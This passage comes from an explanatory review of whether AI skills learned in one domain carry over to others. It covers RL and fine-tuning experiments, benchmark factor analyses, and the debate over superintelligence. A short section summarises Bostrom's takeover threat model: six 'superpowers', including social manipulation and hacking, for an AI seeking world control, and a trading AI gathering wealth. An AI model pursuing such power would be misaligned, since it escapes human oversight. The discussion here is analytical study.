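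Another problem is that the index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a model can get a very high index by learning little mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy by SFT on solutions without long reasoning. Its average in mathematics rose by less than 5 points, compared with 22 for the other SFT model, yet its index on other reasoning was 741.5, by far the highest in the study.

To see why SFT did more harm, Huan and colleagues compared the models' answers with what the base model would have written. In the answer to one short puzzle, the base model ranked 15 of the RL model's tokens differently, but 390 of the SFT model's. In a letter of resignation, the numbers were 14 and 158, and the SFT model's changes included "Hmm" and "Wait", apparently because it had carried over a habit of deliberating to a task that did not need it. The SFT answers were probably longer, which would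 inflate these counts. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. The two methods may need different rates, but without a comparison of several rates, it is unclear how much of the damage came from imitation itself.

### The same mathematics, two different models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same RL experiment, using the same base model and 48,000 problems from the same collection. They then gave those problems to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions.

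| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
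| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and on 6 of those 8 both scores changed by more than two points. Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 and Gemma on 4. The difference need not come from the model families, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and gained much less in mathematics, so it had less to transfer.

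The two Qwen experiments also gave different results. Before training, the same base model scored 54.3 on ACPBench here and 10.7 in the earlier study. The low score probably reflects how the earlier team ran or marked the test, since training on mathematics can hardly have taught the model to plan almost from scratch. With the new starting score, the relative gain on ACPBench is 22 percent instead of 511 percent. Applying the index to Cheng and colleagues' results on the same four reasoning tests gives about 20, close to the earlier figure without ACPBench, though one of the four mathematics tests differs. RL also lowered Qwen's scores on IFEval and HaluEval by about 7 points each, whereas the earlier study found small gains.

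SFT again did more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests and Qwen on 10. Both models scored zero on HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score far higher, so the models must have stopped answering in the required form. Some of the forgetting and some of the transfer reported in these studies is evidently a change in how models present their answers.

### Training as a change of preferred strategy

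Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. For example, a model might solve a counting problem by listing every case or by finding a formula. In their account, RL changes how often the model chooses each strategy, and this change spreads to other problems the model represents similarly.

Let p₀(z) be the probability that the model chooses strategy *z* on a new problem before training. Let rᵢ(z) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of *z* on training problem *i*, and cᵢ the similarity between the new problem and that training problem. Then

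new probability of z ∝ p₀(z) × r₁(z)^c₁ × r₂(z)^c₂ × …

If training has made a strategy four times as likely on one problem, and the similarity is 0.5, the strategy's weight on the new problem doubles. Dividing all the weights by their sum then gives probabilities.

With long training, the formula approaches a limit in which the model uses only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, and keeps its original preferences among them. For example, if a model has three strategies and training favours the last two equally, it stops using the first and keeps its original preference between the other two.

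| Strategy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last two strategies had a combined probability of 0.5, so each one's probability doubles. The model's chance of choosing correctly then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on a new task that requires the third strategy, but falls from 0.5 to zero on one that requires the first. The outcome also depends on the probabilities the model started with, which is how Cheng and colleagues explain the difference between Qwen and Gemma.

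SFT is riskier in this account because it favours only the strategies that appear in the worked solutions. If those solutions always use the second strategy, the probability of the third also falls to zero, even though RL would have rewarded it.

To check whether strategies change, Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before RL and 16 after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the base model used three methods, but after RL all 16 answers used binary search. However, 12.7 percent of the answers after RL used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods may be new, or the base model may use them too rarely for them to show up in 16 answers.

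Scores over many attempts also fit the account. After RL, Qwen solved 33 percent of AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, up from 16 percent. But the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 percent, possibly because some rare but useful methods had become rarer. That is a difference of only two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model almost always failed, the success rate rose from 4 to 10 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent over 1,024 attempts.

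The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot show whether RL creates new ones. Cheng and colleagues do not measure the similarities cᵢ in real networks, so for now the theory can explain gains and losses only after the fact, not predict them. Some failures have little to do with strategy in the usual sense. In one ToolUse example, the model had to request facts about axolotls from another program. After RL, it made the correct request but then invented further steps of the exchange and was marked wrong.

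### Which subjects respond to training in others

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) chose 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and reading tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on one domain at a time with reinforcement learning, then tested them on all six.

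Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance in logic, program prediction and tables improved mainly with training in the same domain. The team suggests that pretraining had already covered the first three subjects well, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out what the model knew. Training in other domains helped less on harder tests than on easier ones, even within mathematics and coding.

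*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Training on any one of four domains raised its MATH500 score by about 20 points, though mathematics helped most and puzzles least. Its logic and puzzle scores barely changed when it trained on other domains. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* that gains from RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems carried over to tests of science and general knowledge. They also used Qwen models, which limits how far the results generalize.

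Harder mathematics problems did not transfer better to other tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one model on problems of mixed difficulty and another on mostly hard ones. The hard problems raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7 percent but lowered the score on HumanEval, a basic programming test, from 82.3 to 73.1. Scores on more demanding coding problems barely changed, while scores on two tests with tables fell on one and rose on the other. The HumanEval result is some evidence against the hope that ever deeper skill in mathematics will improve everything else, but it comes from one small model whose coding accuracy collapsed partway through training.

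The result can be very uneven in published models. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 percent on AIME 2024 but 0.5 percent on zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house. The team's own model of the same size, trained on all six domains, scored 34.9 percent on AIME and 45.2 percent on the puzzles. Since the puzzles give partial credit, a score near zero suggests that the mathematics model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Even so, its skill at hard mathematics problems did not carry over to completing a simple logic grid.

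Mixing domains seems to do little harm. A model trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as the model that specialized in it, and sometimes better. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, it scored 46.2 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 33.1 percent after the same number of training steps on mathematics alone.

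### From games and puzzles to mathematics

If reasoning skills are general, practice at logic puzzles should help with mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tests this with a 7-billion-parameter model that, after pretraining, received SFT and RL on logic puzzles but no training on mathematics. The share of very hard olympiad problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. This gain still depends on pretraining, which presumably included plenty of mathematics, and may also come partly from imitating the worked solutions in the SFT stage.

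Mathematics scores are also unusually easy to raise. If almost any reasoning data raises a Qwen model's score on MATH500 by 20 points, a gain after playing games does not show that the games taught the model any mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random or deliberately wrong rewards improved mathematics scores, particularly in Qwen models. To attribute a gain to the games, researchers would need to show that training on them raises scores more than training with random rewards does.

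*SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model by having it play competitive games against itself, then used a language model to find patterns in the trained model's reasoning about games and mathematics. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72 percent of the game reasoning and 71 percent of the mathematical reasoning, while calculating expected values appeared in 78 percent of the game reasoning and 28 percent of the mathematical reasoning. *SPIRAL* presents these figures as rates of transfer, and its instructions to the language model stated that any pattern found in both domains shows transfer. But the trained model may well have worked through cases in mathematics before it played any games, and only a comparison with its earlier reasoning could show what the games added.

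In *Play to Generalize* (2025), RL on simple games improved overall performance by 12.3 percent, while SFT on game data reduced it by 1.9 percent. The gains depended on the game. Snake, in which the player steers around a grid, helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, while a game about rotating three-dimensional objects helped with angles and lengths. A general effect such as tidier answers should have improved performance on all these topics equally, so the pattern suggests that the model learned something about space from the games and used it in geometry.

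## What released models show across many domains

The experiments on mathematics compared models before and after training in one subject. Outsiders cannot do that with the strongest commercial models, but many groups test them, so there are public scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. The scores are highly correlated, so a model that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at coding and science. It is hard to tell how much of this correlation comes from transfer and how much from developers working on every subject at once.

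### Reducing many scores to one

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single quantity, general intelligence, to account for this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the idea to language models, with benchmarks as the tests.

An invented example with five models shows how the calculation works.

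| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 80 |

1. Rescale the scores on each benchmark so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The three benchmarks then have a total variance of 3.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Here all three correlations are 0.85.
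3. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations.
4. Divide that variance by the number of benchmarks.

If *K* benchmarks all have the same positive correlation *r* with each other, the weights are equal and the result is

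share of variance = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

which gives (1 + 2 × 0.85) / 3 = 0.90. One number per model, in this case simply its average score, accounts for 90 percent of the variance.

The example also shows that a high share can mean little. Models B, C and D have the same average, but each is best at a different subject, and among these three the correlation between any two subjects is −0.5. The general factor exists only because A does badly and E does well in all three subjects. If A came out in 2020 and E in 2026, the factor might reflect six years of work on all three subjects rather than any connection between them.

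Some researchers prefer factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark and describes only the variation the benchmarks share. To decide how many factors to keep, they often generate random tables of the same size and keep only the factors larger than those usually found in the random tables.

### How much one factor explains

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, that had scores on all twelve main benchmarks of a public leaderboard in July 2026. The benchmarks ranged from academic knowledge to professional work and the use of software tools. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance, and no second factor was larger than chance would produce.

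Other recent figures range from about half to 90 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent for another dataset. Krakauer found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks, where the largest eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a possible 5. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance.

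The lowest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, where the first component explains about half the variance. Epoch used only benchmarks created since 2023, and they included tests as different as understanding videos and building factories in a computer game. More varied tests tend to lower the share that the first component explains.

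The general factor's share of the variance also depends on how it is calculated. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests, and later papers disagree about what they found. Krakauer gives the share as 66 percent, while *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives it as 85 percent. According to Zhu, the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.73. Putting that average into the formula above gives 75 percent, which is the first component's lowest possible share when correlations are unequal. The 66 percent must therefore come from a different calculation.

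Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores existed, but on the benchmarks that models had in common, two factors explained over 90 percent of the variance. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points, which can save money on testing. These predictions rely on correlations between scores, so they don't show that improving a model on those five benchmarks would improve it on the rest.

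If skills in different subjects were mostly separate, benchmarks should correlate much better within a subject than between subjects. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (One paragraph of its write-up has these two figures the wrong way round.)

### Why scores can rise together without transfer

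Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

Developers train for many subjects at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains and reports gains in every one. Epoch takes the heavy spending on specialized training data as evidence for the contingent world, but admits that such training might also generalize well. Krakauer adds that models, unlike people taking a test, are not independent of one another. Developers design each model to beat the last, train on overlapping web text, and aim at benchmarks they already know.

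One partial remedy is to remove the effect of time. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Zhu therefore predicted every benchmark score from the model's release date and analysed only the remainder. In a three-factor version, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may be no real drop. Zhu also cites Kearns, who removed the effect of model size from the scores on an older leaderboard and saw the average correlation fall from 0.64 to 0.48.

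A good part of the general factor remains after both adjustments, but that part is not necessarily transfer, because developers who release models in the same month can have very different budgets. The adjustment for time may also remove real transfer. If practice in mathematics makes models better at law, both scores will rise from year to year, and the adjustment will count the rise as an effect of time.

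Krakauer argues that the factor has begun to break up. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers had started training models to reason at length. Four models are far too few to support this conclusion. With four models, at most three components can have any variance, so the first would explain at least a third of it, and usually much more, even if the scores were unrelated.

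A single average leaves out some information that helps predict a model's scores. Zhu predicted scores on each of four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77 percent of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81 percent. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, but those methods also fitted best.

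### What is peculiar to Claude

After removing the general factor, Epoch found a second component of borderline significance. Models at one end did well at operating computers and office tasks, and badly at video and very hard mathematics. The five models furthest toward that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five furthest toward the other end were all from OpenAI.

Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch considers this weak evidence that generalization between tasks has limits. Epoch could not have inferred this from correlations alone, because it also needed to know what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

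The pattern later changed. Epoch's general index estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares this index with versions based only on mathematics or only on software. Claude models still scored higher on software than their general level predicted. In mathematics, however, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level, while earlier models had been further below it. Coding skill may have started to carry over to mathematics, or Anthropic may have trained its models more on mathematics. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

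These indices also cannot show whether models improve equally fast in mathematics and software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts every domain on the scale of the general index, so a score of 160 in mathematics means only that a model does as well in mathematics as expected of one with a general score of 160.

Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that nobody has trained them for. If the scores still followed the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual.

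### A model with and without hacking data

Moonshot has published a comparison that comes much closer to an experiment. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. During development, the model had steadily improved at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both when training the public version and kept the general coding tasks.

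Moonshot then compared the public version with one trained without the removal. In each task, the model receives a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. The programs include the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score of the previous model, Kimi K3.

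| Model | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5 |

Without the security data, the new model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points it had gained over K3, or 83 percent. The percentage slightly understates the effect of removing the data, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, and the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. Measured by the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, the model kept 73 percent of its gain.

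Practice in ordinary coding may not have taught the model most of its hacking. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. K3's original training presumably included plenty of public writing about security, which the later removal did not touch. More practice at long, difficult tasks of any kind may have helped the model use what it already knew. The extra training also covered hundreds of domains, so the comparison with K3 cannot show which of them mattered.

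The two versions of K3.1 Pro make a cleaner comparison, but they show how much security data adds to a model trained on all the other data. It added 9.5 points, or more if the removal missed some security material. The result is good evidence that a developer cannot remove a skill just by leaving the most relevant data out of late training. It is weak evidence of transfer between distant subjects, because hacking and debugging overlap so much. Both require following how a program handles its memory and finding inputs that break it.

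The domains are further apart in the case of an earlier Moonshot model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved the model's scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two text-based tests of academic knowledge. This training is unlikely to have taught the model graduate-level science, but it may have taught it to work through questions more carefully or, as in some of the mathematics experiments, to present its answers better.

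### Proteins and proofs

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task biologists usually leave to specialized models. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result is not due to the language model alone. Running the same process without the language model, as Tan and colleagues did with forecasting systems, would show how much it contributed.

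Even then, the result would not establish transfer. A model called "general-purpose" because of its range of uses may still have been trained on a large share of the published literature on proteins. Moonshot at least had a version of its model without the security data, and the equivalent for the protein designs would be a GPT-6 trained without biology.

The mathematical results of 2026 raise the same issue. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a certain logic problem is for computers, and gave a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, whose central algorithm an internal version of Claude found without human input. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI.

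Claude is a general-purpose model, so at least one of these results came from a line of models that also writes emails and answers legal questions. But a general-purpose model can still owe its best results in mathematics to training on mathematics. Computers can check formal proofs with little computation, which makes mathematics one of the easiest subjects to train on in bulk, and an internal version may have had extra training of this kind.

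A released model that does well in some domains can do far worse in others. Claude Fable 5, for example, failed nearly all the problems in the test of repeated looking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test built around a complex board game and reported that models struggled to learn from playing it.

### How uneven progress is

In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, called the leading models of early 2025 a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people need expertise to know where to trust them. He also observed that the models could do tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for, which would be evidence of transfer if we could be sure of it.

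The evaluation group METR has tried to quantify this unevenness using a model's time horizon, which is the time a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measure to other fields. In early results, the horizons for software, science questions, mathematics contests and video were roughly similar, but the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter.

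METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons grew exponentially in the other domains too. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In a January update that covers only software and related tasks, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR also warned that few tasks in its collection were still too hard for the newest models.

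When horizons grow this fast, a domain with much shorter horizons can be only a few years behind. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings. If horizons for operating a computer also doubled every 131 days, they would reach the present level for software in about 2.4 years. At the slower rate METR found for the whole period since 2019, about 196 days per doubling, this would take 3.6 years.

Performance also varies within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports especially strong results on large tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts time horizons of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since developers can generate as many rewards as their budget allows when a program can grade the task.

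People disagree about how far those gains spread. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to others. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies to the broader view that AI is improving only where answers are easy to check. He thinks people who hold this view mistake AI's weaker performance on other tasks for slow improvement, and he estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check.

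Todd gives examples from several fields. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent. Another benchmark measures how closely models agree with experts when scoring more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Models have also become better at designing efficient experiments in AI research. In a newspaper quiz, readers preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

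These examples are good evidence that progress is not confined to mathematics and code. They are less representative than they look, because benchmarks include only tasks that somebody has found a way to score, so the tasks that are hardest to check are the most likely to be missing. For instance, it is easier to measure whether a model agrees with experts about an argument than whether it can think of a good one, and agreeing may also be easier to do.

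The examples also show how fast models improve, whereas Ord's claim is about how much gains in one domain carry over to others. Todd expects progress to continue on tasks that are hard to check because the usual training methods still work on them, though more slowly, and because skill generalizes to them from tasks that are easier to check. The first reason alone would explain every trend he describes, even with no transfer. So Ord can be right that gains carry over only partly, and Todd can be right that progress is fast almost everywhere, as long as developers keep paying to train models directly on law, finance and writing.

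## Whether superhuman ability in one domain would spread to others

People who expect superintelligence often claim that a machine far better than humans in one field would come to surpass them in others without separate training for each. This is a stronger claim than that machines will improve quickly in many fields at once. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A machine that is superhuman only at mathematics would not meet this definition, so the stronger claim requires an explanation of how its ability would spread.

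### Shared ability, fast learning and instrumental use

Imagine a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but has no training in negotiation. It might already be a superhuman negotiator, because the two fields call for the same abilities:

1. The system proves theorems better than any human.
2. Much of what makes it so good at this, such as planning many steps ahead, also makes a good negotiator.
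3. Its weights can apply this ability to negotiation without further training.
4. The ability is strong enough to make up for its lack of experience with people.
5. So it negotiates better than any human.

Or it might start as a poor negotiator and learn unusually fast:

1. The system proves theorems better than any human.
2. Because it has learned to do this, it needs far fewer examples to learn negotiation.
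3. Somebody can supply those examples, with reliable information about who negotiated well.
4. Its improvement does not level off below the best humans.
5. So it soon negotiates better than any human.

Or it might use one skill to obtain another:

1. The system is superhuman at something that helps to produce or acquire abilities, such as AI research or making money.
2. It can get the computing power, data and permission it needs.
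3. These are enough to build or buy a superhuman negotiator.
4. So it has superhuman negotiation at its disposal, in its own weights, in a successor or in a separate program.

These arguments rest on shared ability, fast learning and instrumental use. The argument from instrumental use applies only to certain starting skills, and theorem proving qualifies only as far as it helps with AI research or earns money. This argument doesn't require the two fields to overlap, so it is unaffected by evidence that training in mathematics sometimes lowers scores elsewhere, which does count against shared ability.

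### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom relies mainly on the idea that ability in one domain can be used to gain ability in others. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of his third chapter, describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice. In the summary's example of how speed differs from numbers, someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one.

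Each form therefore has a different direct reach, which is the set of tasks it is already good at. Bostrom argues that their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for example, could do centuries of research on building better minds in a short time.

This argument starts from broad ability rather than a narrow skill, since all three forms are already very capable across many fields. Bostrom's sixth chapter comes closer to the case of the theorem prover. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the same group's summary of the chapter, he thinks an AI with strong skills in AI research might build its own social skills. He lists six "superpowers" that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A skill counts as a superpower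 only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so a system could be better at hacking than any human and still lack the hacking superpower.

Bostrom does not think that every superhuman skill spreads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote him naming bats, calculators and chess programs as superhuman in narrow domains. They also quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses humans in all intellectual activities, and designing machines is one of them, so his conclusion follows. His argument does not apply to a system that surpasses humans in only one activity, unless that activity is designing machines.

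The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed how much power extra intelligence brings. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant compares to a mouse. His objection applies most directly to instrumental use, which depends on turning ability into resources.

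Members of the reading group discussed one such case, an AI that can only trade shares. One feared that it would gather a large part of the world's wealth, which it or its owners could spend on research into more general AI. Another answered that the world would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. Even if the AI were skilled enough to gain that much wealth, it might not succeed, because other people could stop it from trading.

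### A common core or many separate pieces

Transfer between domains is more plausible if intelligence has a common core. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for something close to this in a debate that began in 2008. He thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in the brain's algorithms rather than its size, and that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind of roughly human ability with the right algorithms. If a few general algorithms account for most of intelligence, a machine that has them should be good at many things.

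His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, thought that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He expected the broad abilities of future superintelligences to come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". On this view, being good at mathematics largely means knowing a lot of mathematics, most of which is useless in a negotiation.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about something. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements, while Yudkowsky considered it hopeless. Language models have since learned far more from ordinary text than Cyc ever contained. But they were trained with vast amounts of data and computing power, as Hanson's view would suggest, and not on a desktop from 2008. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge as the field matured, and most leading models are now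 transformers.

The outcome suggests that a learning method can be general even if the skills it produces are not, a distinction the debate tended to blur. Transformers can learn from text, pictures and proteins, but this does not imply that a transformer trained on proteins has any skill with text. Yudkowsky's reaction to AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion in 2016 was about methods. He wrote that the victory was a sign that advanced AI was near, unlike Deep Blue's at chess, because it suggested that neural networks could generalize somewhat as the human brain does. He did not expect AlphaGo itself to perform other tasks.

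In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality". He expected models to improve gradually until they could improve themselves. If he is right, no single discovery separates narrow systems from general ones, and a model's skills in different fields could improve together because its developers keep enlarging it.

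The experiments on pictures give some support to both sides of the original debate. Pretraining on brackets helped networks learn to classify photographs, so at least some useful operations are common to very different tasks. These operations seem to be elementary, such as comparing tokens or looking one up, and a network can have them without being good at any task. They fall far short of a general ability that would make a superhuman mathematician a superhuman negotiator too.

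The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether superhuman abilities in different domains need to be in one system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which many separate AI services each do a bounded task, some at a superhuman level, and people combine them as needed. Drexler also distinguished the capacity to learn, for which we call a child intelligent, from competence, for which we call an expert intelligent. Developers can separate the two by deploying a trained system with its learning switched off. In the future he described, AI services speed up the development of further services, so superhuman ability could reach almost every field without any one system having all of it.

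### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them. Suppose one system scores 9 in mathematics, 9 in coding and 2 in vision, and another scores 6 in each. The first leads by 6.7 to 6 if the three subjects are weighted equally, but the second leads by 6 to 5.5 if vision counts for half and the others for a quarter each.

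They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors few humans would make. They conclude that excellent performance on one type of task is no reason to assume broader ability. A language model that does well on an IQ test has shown that it is good at such puzzles. In people, a high score may also indicate other abilities, but a correlation found in humans need not hold for a machine.

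One absurd failure does not refute a claim of broad ability, just as one success does not establish it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers that mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifiers understand nothing, but some research suggests that the classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that humans cannot see. Humans also misperceive images, as optical illusions show.

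The case against broad inferences is weaker where abilities are correlated. Among released models, a high score in mathematics does predict high scores in most other subjects. But this pattern depends on how developers have trained models so far. It would probably not hold for a system trained very heavily in mathematics and nothing else, which is the case that matters for the claim about superintelligence.

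The absence of a single scale also does not rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a machine that is better than humans at every task ranks above them however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is much less likely than one with a mixture of superhuman strengths and weaknesses, because AI systems and brains work so differently. That difference is a good reason to expect a machine's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect that some of them will always stay below human level.

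### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects generality as a goal. It argues that even humans are specialists who cannot see their own limits. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program on an ordinary computer can play far better.

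Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. This limit matters for fast learning because a system that could learn negotiation from unlimited data may still fail to learn it from the data that exist.

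Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, if every sequence of ten coin flips is equally likely, no method can predict the next flip correctly more than half the time on average. A method can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and it suits those sequences. But the tasks people care about are a small, related selection of all possible problems, and the theorem does not rule out one method doing well on all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

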